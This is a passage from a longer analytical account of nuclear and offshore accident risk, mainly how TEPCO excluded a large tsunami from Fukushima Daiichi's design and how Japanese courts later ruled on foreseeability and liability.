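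The oil industry had already seen a long blowout in 1979, when the Ixtoc I well, in the Mexican part of the Gulf, blew out in about 50 metres of water and leaked some 3 million barrels over more than nine months. After the 2010 spill, which eventually cost BP more than $60 billion, four other oil companies committed $1 billion to a system for capping and containing deep-water wells.

The White House's Council on Environmental Quality used the well's permits as a case study in its review of the regulator. According to *2010 Oil Spill* (2011), an account of the environmental rules involved, the renamed regulator then stopped applying this exemption in the Gulf until it finished its own review.

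### Core melts against reactor-years

An accident may happen even if regulators were right to call it improbable. To test their estimates, one has to compare the number of accidents with the number they predicted. The Kemeny Commission tried this for Three Mile Island. It concluded from the Reactor Safety Study that an accident of this kind "should have been expected" in the more than 400 reactor-years that American reactors had run.

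This finding is hard to reconcile with the study's estimate for core melts, because at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in 400 reactor-years is only 2%. The finding makes sense if "an accident like that" means a small leak that operators might mishandle, which is much more likely than a core melt. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the Kemeny Commission, counted health effects instead. He stressed that 480 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States had produced no identifiable effect on the public's physical health, which was also true because the containment at Three Mile Island had held.

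Worldwide, three accidents have melted a large part of the core of a commercial power reactor: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactor cores melted. The table compares these accidents with the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. Reactor-year totals are rounded. The last column gives the chance of at least as many accidents if the estimate was right and accidents are independent.

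| Reactors and period | Reactor-years | Accidents | Predicted number | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States to October 1979 | 480 | 1 | 0.024 | 2.4% |
| World to March 2011 | 14,000 | 3 | 0.7 | 3.4% |
| World to 2026 | 20,000 | 3 | 1.0 | 8% |
| United States to 2026 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 22% |

People usually make this comparison just after an accident, when it looks worst for the study. Since Fukushima, the world's reactors have run for about 6,000 more reactor-years without another such accident, so the chance in the third row is higher than in the second.

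Three accidents are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. Three in 20,000 reactor-years is about one in 6,700, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 2,300 to one in 32,000, which includes the study's estimate. Counting Fukushima's three reactors separately raises the rate to one melted core in 4,000 reactor-years, although a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Including smaller fuel melts, such as those at the Fermi 1 breeder near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, would raise it further.

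Defenders of nuclear power can again object that designs differ. The Reactor Safety Study covered American water-cooled reactors, whereas Chernobyl was a Soviet type whose chain reaction could run away in a way theirs cannot. Operators also improved training and equipment after each accident, so an average over the whole period may overstate today's risk. Critics can answer that the industry discovered each of these differences after the accident, and that a prediction for one design has limited use if plants of other designs keep running. Both sides have a point, and there have been too few accidents to measure how much the risk has fallen.

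The record does show that the AEC's figure for Class 9 accidents, 10^-8 a year, was almost certainly far too low. At that rate, the expected number in 20,000 reactor-years is 0.0002, and the chance of even one such accident is one in 5,000. The convention that kept core melts out of environmental reviews relied on this figure. The study's calculated estimate may have been too low as well, but the record does not rule that estimate out.

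### The exclusions that held

This section covers Three Mile Island, Blayais and Deepwater Horizon because an excluded event happened at each. Suppose regulators exclude 1,000 scenarios after correctly estimating that each has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. Over 40 years, about four of the events will happen. A history of those four would read like a series of blunders, even though the estimates were correct. The three accidents can therefore show how an exclusion goes wrong, but not how often this happens.

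Ignored warnings raise the same problem. Dunn's memo stands out because the accident he described happened, and nobody has counted the equally urgent memos at Babcock & Wilcox about accidents that never did. But acting on a warning can be worthwhile even if most warnings are wrong. If only one in 1,000 concerned a real accident costing $1 billion, it would still be worth spending up to $1 million on each. A new instruction for operators cost much less than that. The criticism doesn't depend on hindsight in either case, since Dunn was responding to something that had already happened at another plant, and the operator of Blayais had itself decided before the storm that the dykes were too low.

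The criticism of the planning for Deepwater Horizon depends on it more. Ixtoc I and the rule's exception for deep water were good reasons to examine the risk of a blowout more closely, but preparing for one was expensive. A $1 billion containment system that could have avoided most of a $60 billion loss was worth building only if the chance of such a spill during its lifetime was more than about one in 60. Before 2010, reasonable people could have disagreed about whether the chance was that high.

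Most excluded events have never happened. For example, no commercial power reactor's pressure vessel has burst in service, the event that the Freiburg court wanted the Wyhl reactor to withstand. But even 20,000 reactor-years without a burst are far too few to confirm a probability such as one in ten million a year.

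## Fukushima: how a 15-metre tsunami was left out of the plan

The plans for Fukushima Daiichi also excluded a large tsunami for a long time. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owns the plant on Japan's north-east coast, got its first construction permit there in 1966. By 2009 it had raised its design estimate for the highest tsunami from about 3 metres to about 6. A 2008 calculation for its own engineers had put the height at up to 15.7 metres. On 11 March 2011 the sea flooded parts of the site to about that height, and three reactor cores melted.

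### A bluff cut down to 10 metres

The site was once a coastal bluff about 30 metres high. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), two tsunami scientists from outside Japan, recount in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that TEPCO cut it down to 10 metres. Lower ground made it easier to bring in equipment and to pump up seawater to cool the reactors. It also put the buildings closer to bedrock, which reduces the shaking in an earthquake, but left them less protected from the sea.

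When TEPCO applied for its permits, there was no guideline for choosing a design tsunami. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report (Interim Report)*, the company used the highest wave on record, which was 3.122 metres at the nearby port of Onahama, from an earthquake off Chile in 1960. (Engineers measure heights at the plant from a reference mark at that port, about 0.7 metres below the mean sea level of Tokyo Bay.) The seawater pumps stood at 4 metres, less than a metre above the design wave, and most of the emergency diesel generators in the basements were at about 2 metres.

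Chronicles described far larger waves on this coast. A 1974 catalogue lists major tsunamis in 869 (the Jogan tsunami) and 1611. It cites 19 studies of the Jogan tsunami published between 1868 and 1969, so researchers had written about it well before TEPCO chose its design wave.

### Two forecasts in 2002

In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for calculating the highest tsunami at a nuclear plant. It divides the sea east of Japan into eight segments and assigns each a maximum earthquake based on a historical event. Engineers then use a computer to vary the details of the fault, such as its position and angle, and take the highest wave that results. The largest known earthquake off Fukushima struck in 1938 and had a magnitude of about 7.5. Based on that earthquake, the method gave a tsunami of up to 5.7 metres, and TEPCO raised some of its seawater pumps.

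The method allows for errors in the details of a past earthquake, but not for an earthquake larger than any recorded in that segment. Varying the fault angle of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake doesn't account for a magnitude 8.2 earthquake, which releases about 11 times as much energy.

Five months later a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, said that such an earthquake, a "tsunami earthquake" of about magnitude 8.2, could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. A tsunami earthquake raises a much higher wave than its shaking would suggest. One in 1896, further north, sent water up to 38 metres above sea level and killed 22,000 people.

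No such earthquake appeared in the records for the sea off Fukushima, but those records went back only about four centuries. If the annual probability of such an earthquake there is 1 in 1,000, the chance that a 400-year record contains none is 0.999^400, or about 67%. An empty record is therefore likely even if the danger is real. A 2001 study had suggested that large tsunamis hit the coast every 800 to 1,100 years.

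Seismologists disagreed about the forecast. The government's investigation committee interviewed several of them for *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of its final report. The chapter describes one group who accepted the forecast and another who expected tsunami earthquakes only in particular places. Hardly anybody expected a magnitude 9 earthquake, because a popular theory held that such earthquakes occur only where the sinking plate is young. After the Sumatra earthquake of 2004, two papers argued that one could happen at any such plate boundary, but Japan's disaster planners do not seem to have considered them.

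The council that plans for disasters across Japan also left out the forecast earthquake, although many members of its expert panel had argued for including it. The council's secretariat explained that once an earthquake was on the list, authorities would be legally obliged to plan for it, so the case for listing it had to be persuasive. In 2006 the panel limited the list to earthquakes that had already happened.

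### A frequency of 1 in 10,000

When experts disagree, a probabilistic calculation can give weight to both sides. The civil engineers' society was developing one based on a "logic tree". If w is the weight given to the view that tsunami earthquakes can strike anywhere along the trench, then the frequency of a wave above a given height is

f = w f₁ + (1 − w) f₂

where f₁ is the frequency on that view and f₂ is the frequency on the rival view. Suppose each view gets half the weight. On the first, a wave higher than 10 metres reaches the plant once in 2,000 years, and on the second it never does. The result is 1 in 4,000 a year, or about a 1% chance in 40 years. A disagreement among experts lowers the estimate in this example by half, whereas a method that must either include the earthquake or leave it out can lower it to zero.

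TEPCO tried out the probabilistic method on Fukushima and presented the results at a conference in July 2006. According to the committee's chapter, TEPCO estimated the probability of a tsunami above the design level at around 10^-4 a year. The company concluded that tsunamis did not add much to the risk of core damage.

That conclusion holds only if most such tsunamis would leave the cores intact. If tsunamis exceed the design level once in 10,000 years and half of them cause a core melt, tsunamis alone would cause a melt once in 20,000 years, which is the rate the Reactor Safety Study estimated for all causes combined. A single tsunami could also damage several of the plant's six reactors. TEPCO was testing an unfinished method, so it had some reason not to base its design on the result. It kept using the civil engineers' 2002 method, which assumed no tsunami earthquake off Fukushima.

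### 15.7 metres

In September 2006 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission revised its guide on earthquakes, and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), told operators to check their plants against it. The check had to cover any tsunami that could reasonably be expected during a plant's life, even one with a "very low probability". A small group of civil engineers did this work at TEPCO, and by about December 2007 they had decided to adopt the government's 2002 forecast.

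*TEPCO and its governance*, Okuyama's chapter in a ten-year review of the accident, reconstructs what happened next from testimony and court records. In the spring of 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated the wave for the group by placing the fault model of the 1896 earthquake off Fukushima. In the model, the wave was 8.4 to 10.2 metres high at the shore, but water running up onto the land reached as much as 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. The reactor buildings there stood at 10 metres.

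The engineers began studying an offshore breakwater and a seawall on the site, but their superiors were sceptical. Kazuhiko Yamashita, the second-in-command of their department, later told prosecutors that the figure made him uncomfortable and that measures against such a wave seemed unrealistic, though he admitted having no particular scientific grounds. Masao Yoshida, who headed the department and later ran the plant during the accident, thought that what academics call possible is not always fit to use in a design.

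On 31 July 2008 the group presented its case to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. Muto decided that TEPCO would ask the civil engineers' society to study the forecast and would keep the existing design tsunami until the society answered. Makoto Takao, one of the engineers, testified that he "lost heart". His colleague Toshimichi Kaneto expected the society to confirm that a large tsunami was possible, since he knew of nothing that could overturn the forecast. He thought TEPCO would still build protection, only later. Their manager, Toshiaki Sakai, regarded the decision as "buying time".

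The study took years. According to TEPCO's interim report, the company made its request to the society in June 2009, nearly eleven months after the meeting, but TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* lists a first request in 2008. TEPCO staff later told an American committee that they had expected the review to end in 2012 and a new method to appear in 2013.

The decision to wait also blocked other work. In the summer of 2009 the group proposed forming a team from several departments to plan protection for the whole plant. Sakai consulted the manager responsible for protecting equipment against earthquakes, who asked whether he could trouble busy manufacturers when nobody had settled the water level. Sakai thought this was a fair objection. His group could not settle the level because the society was now studying it.

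### What the regulator heard

NISA also had chances to ask about larger tsunamis. On 24 June 2009 an expert panel discussed TEPCO's interim safety report, and Yukinobu Okamura, a geologist at a government institute, asked why it did not mention the Jogan tsunami. *Why was Introduction of Station Blackout Regulation Late?* (Miyasaka, 2021) says TEPCO replied that there was little sign of damage and that the 1938 earthquake was a suitable basis for design. NISA's officials said the final report would deal with Jogan. The following month NISA accepted the interim report with Jogan still left out.

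At the end of 2008, TEPCO had already used a draft model of the Jogan earthquake to calculate its tsunami, and got 8.7 to 9.2 metres at the shore. In September 2009, according to a newspaper report that Miyasaka cites, the company told NISA orally that a tsunami might exceed 6 metres, and NISA gave no special instructions. The same year TEPCO updated its calculation with the 2002 method, got 6.1 metres and raised its pumps again.

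The company also dug for sand left by old tsunamis. By March 2010 it had found deposits north of the plant, at elevations of up to 4 metres, but none in the south of the prefecture, and it concluded that it needed more research. A lack of sand is weak evidence against past tsunamis where the coast was steep. One Japanese seismologist remarked that a high cliff had stood on the site, so an old wave would have left no record of damage there.

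On 3 March 2011 TEPCO met officials who were preparing a new edition of the government's earthquake forecast. The draft warned that huge tsunamis had repeatedly struck the coast as far south as central Fukushima, and TEPCO asked for different wording. Okuyama reports that a draft of 8 March added a sentence about insufficient data, much as TEPCO had wanted. The government committee, however, says that officials meant only to remove misleading expressions, and that the version published after the disaster did not reflect TEPCO's request.

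NISA did not see the larger figures until a meeting of 30 or 40 minutes on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (Kageyama, 2012) describes a three-page paper stamped "handle with care", which summarised studies suggesting a tsunami of about 10 metres. TEPCO promised a new assessment of the plant by October. Masaru Kobayashi, who headed NISA's earthquake-safety section, said he had never seen the estimates before and had asked for a speedy response. A TEPCO spokeswoman pointed out that the government ordered no immediate action.

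### TEPCO's defence

TEPCO has argued that the 2008 figure was only a trial. A spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that the company had done the analysis voluntarily, "assuming severe conditions without reasonable wave source models". A wave source model is a description of where a fault slips, over what area and how far. The calculated tsunami height depends on these inputs, and nobody had agreed on them for the trench off Fukushima.

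This is true, but experts cannot base a source model on records of an earthquake that has not happened yet. An operator that waits for an agreed model before it protects a plant therefore excludes almost every earthquake without a local precedent. The 2002 method did not clearly support such a policy. A journal paper summarising the method says the design tsunami should be the highest among historical "and possible future tsunamis". The paper's lead author worked for TEPCO at the time.

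Because the model was missing, the wave could also have turned out lower or higher than 15.7 metres. TEPCO's second calculation used a different earthquake, reconstructed partly from sand deposits, and it too gave a wave several metres above the design level. Both calculations relied on computer models of the same stretch of coast, so they were not fully independent, but together they made it less likely that one bad assumption explained the whole result.

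TEPCO's better argument is that seismologists disagreed and the disaster council left the earthquake out. A company could reasonably say that it should not have to know more than the government's own planners. But the council had to justify legal duties for many towns, and it chose mainly earthquakes that had already happened. The rules for nuclear plants covered events of very low probability, so an earthquake too uncertain to justify those duties could still matter for a plant.

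TEPCO also points out that the 2011 earthquake matched neither forecast. At magnitude 9.0, it was the largest ever measured in Japan, and it ruptured an area about 500 kilometres long. TEPCO could not have been expected to predict it, but to protect the plant the company needed only to foresee water above 10 metres, and it had already calculated such a height for a smaller earthquake.

At the illustrative frequency of 1 in 4,000 a year, the chance of such a wave during a five-year wait for the study is only about 1 in 800, so Muto's decision would usually have done no harm. But if the resulting accident cost $100 billion, removing that chance would be worth up to $125 million. Temporary measures that cost less than that would have made sense before the study was finished, even to someone who gave the forecast only an even chance of being right.

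### A wall or a higher generator

A seawall would have been expensive. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), an American review, says that protecting the plant against a 10-metre wave might have meant rebuilding much of the harbour front. It gives no price, but other Japanese projects suggest how much such work can cost. After a tsunami hit the island of Okushiri in 1993, Japan spent over $600 million there on an 11-metre seawall, about 20 kilometres of coastal protection and a rebuilt town. The Kamaishi breakwater, which the 2011 tsunami largely destroyed, cost nearly $1.5 billion.

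The Council also lists less disruptive measures. TEPCO could have moved generators, batteries and switchgear to higher levels, sealed the entrances to buildings, or placed spare equipment uphill. These might not have kept out all the water in 2011, but they could have reduced the damage and given operators more time. (The Supreme Court of Japan later doubted that measures based on the government's forecast would have prevented the accident.)

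The engineers who believed in the large wave were not well placed to propose such measures, because they knew about seawalls and breakwaters but not much about what water would do inside a reactor building. The engineers who knew the reactors took the tsunami less seriously. The team that was proposed in 2009 would have combined the two groups' knowledge. Okuyama adds that the tsunami group rarely met senior managers, and that Sakai encouraged his subordinates to take up smoking so that they could meet people in the smoking room.

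TEPCO did respond to earthquake risk. After an earthquake shook another of its plants in 2007, the company installed a fire-protection system at Fukushima that could also inject water into the reactors, and built an earthquake-resistant emergency centre. Both helped in 2011. The National Research Council found it "puzzling" that TEPCO did not act with similar urgency on the 2008 calculation.

### A rule that power would come back

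The tsunami was dangerous mainly because it could cut off electricity. Engineers call the loss of all alternating current, from both the grid and the plant's own generators, a station blackout. Batteries then run instruments and some valves for a few hours. Japan's design guide covered station blackouts in Guideline 27, which the Nuclear Safety Commission had carried over from a 1977 guide.

Guideline 27 required a plant to survive a short blackout, which in practice meant one of at least 30 minutes. According to the commentary, a long blackout "need not be considered", because workers could restore the power lines or repair the generators. Recovery was assumed, so no operator had to show how long it would take after a particular earthquake or flood.

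A working group of the commission looked at the subject again in 1993 and noted that the United States and France required plants to prepare for longer blackouts. It judged the danger smaller in Japan, where the grid was very reliable, but also recommended that each plant estimate its risk of core damage from a blackout. Miyasaka, a former employee of Japan's nuclear research institute, writes that these comments were "completely forgotten". After the flood at Blayais, France's operator increased the length of the blackout assumed in its studies from one day to three.

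The Japanese reasoning works if the grid and the generators fail for unrelated reasons. If a plant loses the grid for a long time once in 100 years, and all its generators fail in one of every 1,000 such cases, a long blackout happens once in 100,000 years. But if an earthquake and tsunami that destroy both strike once in 4,000 years, they alone cause long blackouts 25 times as often, and the damage also keeps repair crews away.

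Japan began preparing in 1992 for accidents worse than its plants were designed for, but operators did so voluntarily and considered only causes inside the plant, such as failed equipment. Shunsuke Kondo, who chaired several of the committees involved, told the government's investigators that he had intended to include external events in a second round of reviews ten years later. He said a committee he chaired on safety goals had discussed earthquakes, fires and volcanoes, but not tsunamis. One of TEPCO's voluntary measures allowed each reactor to draw power from a neighbouring reactor, which would not help if a tsunami flooded both.

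### Three reactors without power

The earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. Units 1, 2 and 3, which were running, shut down automatically. The shaking cut the plant off from the grid, and the diesel generators started. The main wave, roughly 13 metres high near the shore, arrived at about 15:36. The water around Units 1 to 4 was up to 5.5 metres deep.

Water poured into the basements through doorways, air intakes, hatches and pipe openings. It disabled 12 of the plant's 13 generators and the pumps that carried heat to the sea. It also soaked the switchgear, so power trucks had almost nothing to connect to. Units 1 and 2 lost their batteries as well, and their operators could no longer read the instruments.

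Unit 1 failed first, and its fuel damage began an estimated four to seven hours after the blackout. Workers got fresh water into the reactor with fire engines at 5:46 the next morning, about 14 hours after the wave. That afternoon, hydrogen that had formed as it did at Three Mile Island exploded in the upper part of the building.

Units 2 and 3 stayed cooled for longer because they had pumps driven by the reactors' own steam. Unit 3 lost cooling after about 36 hours and Unit 2 after about 71. Fire engines can inject water only at low pressure, so workers first had to release steam from the reactors. The valves needed electricity, so the workers collected car batteries to operate them. They did not restore cooling to either unit in time. Hydrogen explosions wrecked the Unit 3 building on 14 March and the Unit 4 building, whose reactor held no fuel, on 15 March.

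The authorities ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. The first power line to the site came back on 18 March, after a week without outside power. The guideline had allowed for 30 minutes. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6, on slightly higher ground, had survived and kept Units 5 and 6 supplied with power. Both reached a safe, cold state on 20 March.

### Onagawa and Tokai

The same tsunami struck three other nuclear plants on that coast, and all three kept or regained their cooling. The table gives heights in metres, from the National Research Council and from Synolakis and Kânoğlu. The ground levels do not account for the land sinking in the earthquake.

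| Plant | Tsunami | Main ground level | Design tsunami before 2011 | Power that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 13 | 14.8 | 13.6 | One of five grid lines, most generators |
| Fukushima Daiichi, Units 1–4 | 13 | 10 | 6.1 | None |
| Fukushima Daini | 9 | 12 | 5.2 | One grid line, some generators |
| Tokai Daini | 5.4 | 8 | 5.7 | Two of three generators |

Onagawa was the plant closest to the earthquake. In 1968 its operator, the Tohoku Electric Power Company, had set up a committee that interviewed local people about past tsunamis. From the waves of 1896 and 1933, the committee estimated a maximum of about 3 metres, almost the same as TEPCO's figure. But it also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611. It did not know how high those two had been at the site, and chose ground at 14.8 metres.

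The two companies therefore began with nearly the same number but treated it differently. Tohoku recognised that 3 metres reflected only recent memory, so it added a large margin for larger tsunamis. It also kept checking its estimate. A study in the late 1980s gave 9.1 metres, and in 2002 the civil engineers' method gave 13.6 metres when the company assumed earthquakes of magnitude 8.3 and 8.6. TEPCO had used the same method that year but assumed a magnitude of 7.5.

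Onagawa's margin was still narrow. The ground sank about a metre during the earthquake, which left the site less than a metre above the wave. Water came up through a seawater conduit into a basement and disabled two generators. If the wave had been two metres higher, Onagawa might now be considered another failure, even though its builders had made the more careful choice.

Tokai Daini, about 100 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi, faced a much lower wave, and smaller decisions were enough to save it. In 2007 Ibaraki Prefecture published a tsunami map, and officials in its nuclear safety division noticed that the map showed a higher water level at the plant than the plant was designed for. The operator raised its design tsunami from 4.9 to 5.7 metres and built a new 6.1-metre wall around the seawater pumps, which it finished on 9 March 2011. Two days later the wave reached 5.4 metres and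 disabled one pump, which put one generator out of action, but the other two generators powered the reactor's cooling.

Under the prefecture's scenario, the tsunami would reach only 4.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO had already planned for 5.7 metres, so it took no further action. Tokai's operator did well with the information it had, but nobody at Tokai foresaw a wave like the one that hit Fukushima Daiichi, and its wall would not have stopped such a wave.

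TEPCO had also underestimated the tsunami at Fukushima Daini, its plant 12 kilometres south of Daiichi. One power line from the grid survived there, so the control rooms kept their instruments. Workers replaced damaged motors and laid nearly 9 kilometres of temporary cable, and all four reactors shut down safely. The wave was lower and the ground higher than at Daiichi, but the National Research Council thought the outcome could have been far worse without that line.

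### A man-made disaster?

In July 2012 an independent commission of the Japanese parliament, NAIIC, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen. According to Okuyama, TEPCO had said in its final report a month earlier that employees had never imagined such an earthquake and tsunami and could not possibly have done so.

The government's Investigation Committee, which interviewed 772 people, was less emphatic. Its *Wrap-up and Recommendations* gives the earthquake and tsunami as the main direct causes, but adds that poor precautions and a poor emergency response made the accident so serious.

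Synolakis and Kânoğlu come closer to the parliamentary commission's view. They write that good practice is to assume that the largest known earthquake can strike anywhere along the coast, and find it inconceivable that neighbouring plants assumed such different earthquakes. They also criticise TEPCO's last study before the accident, presented in November 2010, which again arrived at 5.7 metres. Its computer model used a 20-metre grid, too coarse to show the breakwater in detail, while other researchers had used a 2-metre grid to model a harbour of similar size in Greece.

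Their criticism of the design earthquake is strong because another Japanese company had made a different choice at Onagawa with the same method. They go too far when they suggest that no experienced scientist could have accepted TEPCO's assumption, since the government committee found serious seismologists on both sides. Part of the disagreement may arise because seismologists ask which earthquakes are likely, while an engineer designing a reactor has to ask which ones nobody can safely rule out.

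Whether the accident was man-made depends on how much someone would have had to foresee to prevent it. Almost nobody expected a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima, and TEPCO cannot fairly be blamed for failing to expect one. But several of its engineers and managers knew from 2008 that water might rise above the reactor site, and that the existing defences were designed on the assumption that it would not. That was enough to see that the generators were in the wrong place, even without predicting the 2011 earthquake.

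In 2013 TEPCO's new management published its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan*, which, by Okuyama's account, acknowledged that the disaster was partly man-made. But in court the company continued to call its earlier precautions appropriate. Neither the reform plan nor the official investigations described in detail how managers had turned down the tsunami group in 2008 and 2009. Prosecutors knew about this by 2013, but the public did not hear the engineers' account until they testified at a criminal trial that began in 2017.

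## Was the tsunami foreseeable? The Japanese court rulings

Japanese courts heard three kinds of case about the accident. Residents sued the state for not making TEPCO protect the plant. Court-appointed lawyers prosecuted three former TEPCO executives for negligence, in the trial at which the company's engineers testified. Shareholders sued five former executives on the company's behalf. In each kind of case, judges had to consider whether the defendants could have foreseen the tsunami and what they should have done about it. Much of the evidence was the same, above all the government's 2002 forecast and TEPCO's 2008 calculation of a 15.7-metre wave.

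TEPCO itself was liable to the residents whether or not the tsunami was foreseeable, because Japan's nuclear compensation law makes operators pay for nuclear damage even if they were not negligent.

### Would a wall have stopped the wave?

Under the State Redress Act, the state must pay compensation for failing to use a regulatory power if the failure was "extremely unreasonable" and using the power would have prevented the harm. In these cases, the minister of economy, trade and industry had the power to order an operator to alter or stop using a plant that fell short of the technical standards.

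Lower courts disagreed about both conditions. In September 2020 the Sendai High Court held that the minister could have foreseen a wave above the site by the end of 2002 and should have acted by the end of 2006. It found that the residents had named plausible protective measures and that the state had not shown these would have failed. Less than four months later, the Tokyo High Court ruled the opposite way in another suit. According to Jiji Press' *福島第1原発事故、国の責任否定 津波予見できず* (2021), the Tokyo judges found that the forecast conflicted with the civil engineers' method of the same year, and that neither a seawall nor watertight doors would have prevented the accident.

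The Supreme Court of Japan ruled on four such suits on 17 June 2022 and cleared the state by three votes to one. The majority did not say whether the minister could have foreseen the wave. It accepted the 2008 calculation as a reasonable estimate of the worst tsunami imaginable at the time, and asked what would have happened if the minister had ordered TEPCO to protect the plant against a tsunami of that size.

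Japanese operators protected reactors from tsunamis by keeping the whole site dry, so TEPCO would probably have responded to an order by building a seawall. In the calculation, the wave rose above the 10-metre ground at the south-east of the site but stayed below it along the east front, so the builders would have concentrated on the south-east. The real wave came over both sides and flooded the area around the buildings up to 5.5 metres deep, compared with a calculated maximum of about 2.6 metres. The majority concluded that a lot of water would probably have got past such a wall and might well still have knocked out the emergency power. It held that the state did not owe damages because an order might not have prevented the accident.

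Justice Hiroyuki Kanno, who presided, thought TEPCO and the state had both been "excessively slow" to examine the forecast. But he found no expert who, before the accident, had seriously argued for protecting the buildings as well as building a wall. He wrote that a hospital is not negligent for lacking equipment that no standard requires and other hospitals do not have. He also thought the state should bear the largest share of the victims' relief, whether or not it was at fault, because the whole nation had promoted nuclear power.

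Justice Koichi Kusano applied a test more favourable to the residents. He asked whether the unprotected plant would have melted down if the forecast earthquake had struck instead of the real one, and thought it probably would not have. The forecast was modelled on the 1896 earthquake, which shook the land only weakly, so the power lines should have survived. The water at Units 1 and 2 would have been only about a metre deep in most places. Unit 3 was drawing power through Unit 2 that day because of construction work, and Unit 4's fuel was in its storage pool.

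Kusano was "filled with horror" that so much depended on luck, but he held that the court could not ignore the facts of that day. He reasoned that the forecast wave would have done little harm even without a wall, and that a wall would not have stopped the real wave from doing great harm. His argument about causation is good, but no regulator in 2008 could have counted on building work at Unit 3. Kusano conceded that the dependence on luck could be a strong reason to find that the state had neglected its duty to act.

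The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), an anti-nuclear group in Tokyo, complains in *Supreme Court Ruling Rejects National Government Responsibility for Fukushima Evacuees* that the court avoided a clear answer on foreseeability. Lower courts have since done the same. In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court dismissed a claim against the state "whether or not" the minister could have foreseen the forecast tsunami, according to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Justice. The education ministry (MEXT) reports in *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026) that this ruling and seven other high court rulings in residents' suits, with about 1,900 plaintiffs in total, became final on 22 January 2026.

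### Miura's dissent

Justice Mamoru Miura reasoned that the law gave the minister this power to prevent even extremely rare disasters, on the basis of the latest knowledge. Neither the operator's profits nor the public's wish for electricity could excuse a failure to use it. He held that the minister could not wait for an earthquake forecast that everybody accepted, because such forecasts are always uncertain. In his view, the minister should have ordered TEPCO to act by about July 2003, which allowed a year to study the forecast and was more than seven and a half years before the accident.

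Miura also described how the regulator, NISA, asked TEPCO about the forecast in August 2002. TEPCO consulted one member of the committee that produced the forecast, who had objected to its conclusion, and told NISA that it would use a probabilistic method to deal with tsunami earthquakes. NISA accepted this without doing its own check.

He also disagreed with the majority about the wall. The calculation had shown water reaching around 10 metres near the intake pumps on the east side, about level with the site. He reasoned that no model of a future earthquake is accurate enough to justify leaving that side open, so a careful designer would have protected it too.

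Miura focused mainly on the years before a wall was ready, when a single flood could disable all the emergency power equipment. TEPCO could have sealed the rooms that held this equipment much sooner than it could have built a wall, and nuclear plants in Japan and abroad already had some watertight rooms. The majority relied on the industry's practice of building walls, but Miura found no rule that prescribed it. It also appeared that no plant had been licensed on the basis of a wall before the forecast. Operators had relied on high ground, and at Fukushima that ground had turned out to be too low.

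It is uncertain whether sealed rooms would have held against the real wave. Miura noted that the wave did no significant damage to the outer walls and pillars of the main buildings, and that the buildings kept some of the water out even with hardly any sealing. But doors designed for 2.6 metres of water would have faced up to 5.5 metres, which more than doubles the pressure at the foot of the door, even without counting the force of moving water and debris. Doubling the required strength for safety would have left no margin. Some rooms might therefore have flooded anyway. However, a partly effective wall would have lowered the water level, and the plant did not need every generator to survive, so Miura's "probably" is defensible, though not certain.

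### The criminal trial

Prosecutors decided not to prosecute, but a citizens' panel that reviews such decisions forced an indictment. The defendants were Tsunehisa Katsumata, TEPCO's former chairman, and two former vice-presidents, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto. Muto was the manager who had decided in 2008 to send the forecast out for study. According to the charges, their negligence had injured 13 people and caused the deaths of 44 hospital patients and care-home residents whom the authorities had to evacuate. Masahide Maeda, a criminal law scholar, called it a borderline case, as the prosecutors' refusal to charge anyone suggested.

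The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three defendants in September 2019, and the Tokyo High Court upheld the verdict in January 2023. The high court reasoned that how clearly they had to foresee the danger depended on what they were supposed to do about it. The prosecution argued only that TEPCO should have shut the plant down until a seawall or other works were finished, not that it could have finished them in time to prevent the accident. Because a power company has a legal duty to supply electricity, the judges required a strong warning before it had to stop a large plant, namely information that showed a "realistic possibility" of a wave above 10 metres.

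The forecast did not meet this test. The high court accepted that TEPCO could not ignore it, since many experts had agreed on it. But those experts had treated the whole trench as one zone largely because they could not rule out an earthquake in any part of it. In March 2003 the same government body graded its confidence in the location and the probability as "somewhat low". Disaster planners had not built the forecast into their plans. The calculation of 15.7 metres also combined the forecast with the civil engineers' method, which assumed no earthquake source in that part of the trench.

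On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro. Katsumata had died the previous October. Without reassessing the seismology, the justices held that the high court's view of the forecast was not irrational, given the low grades and the evidence that nuclear regulators and local authorities had not fully adopted it. Miura had already answered the argument about the grades in 2022, writing that the experts had marked their confidence down because they had little data, but still expected that such an earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench.

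Maeda considered the decision the expected result under Japanese negligence law. Kusano agreed with the decision but thought the prosecution had chosen the wrong charge. He wrote that TEPCO had a duty to report the 2008 calculation to the state promptly but took more than two years and ten months to do so. Reactors had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and could not restart until they complied with any order to protect them. If the minister had issued such an order, all the reactors on the 10-metre ground would have been shut down within 13 months.

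TEPCO received the result around April 2008, 35 months before the tsunami. That left about 22 months for TEPCO to report it and for the minister to respond. Kusano cautioned that whether the minister would have issued the order without delay would need close examination.

His opinion is hard to reconcile with the 2022 ruling he had joined. The majority in that case assumed that the minister had issued the order and considered only what kind of wall TEPCO would have built. If an order in 2008 or 2009 would also have kept the reactors shut until the wall was finished, they would not have been running when the wave came, even if the wall was badly designed.

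### Thirteen trillion yen

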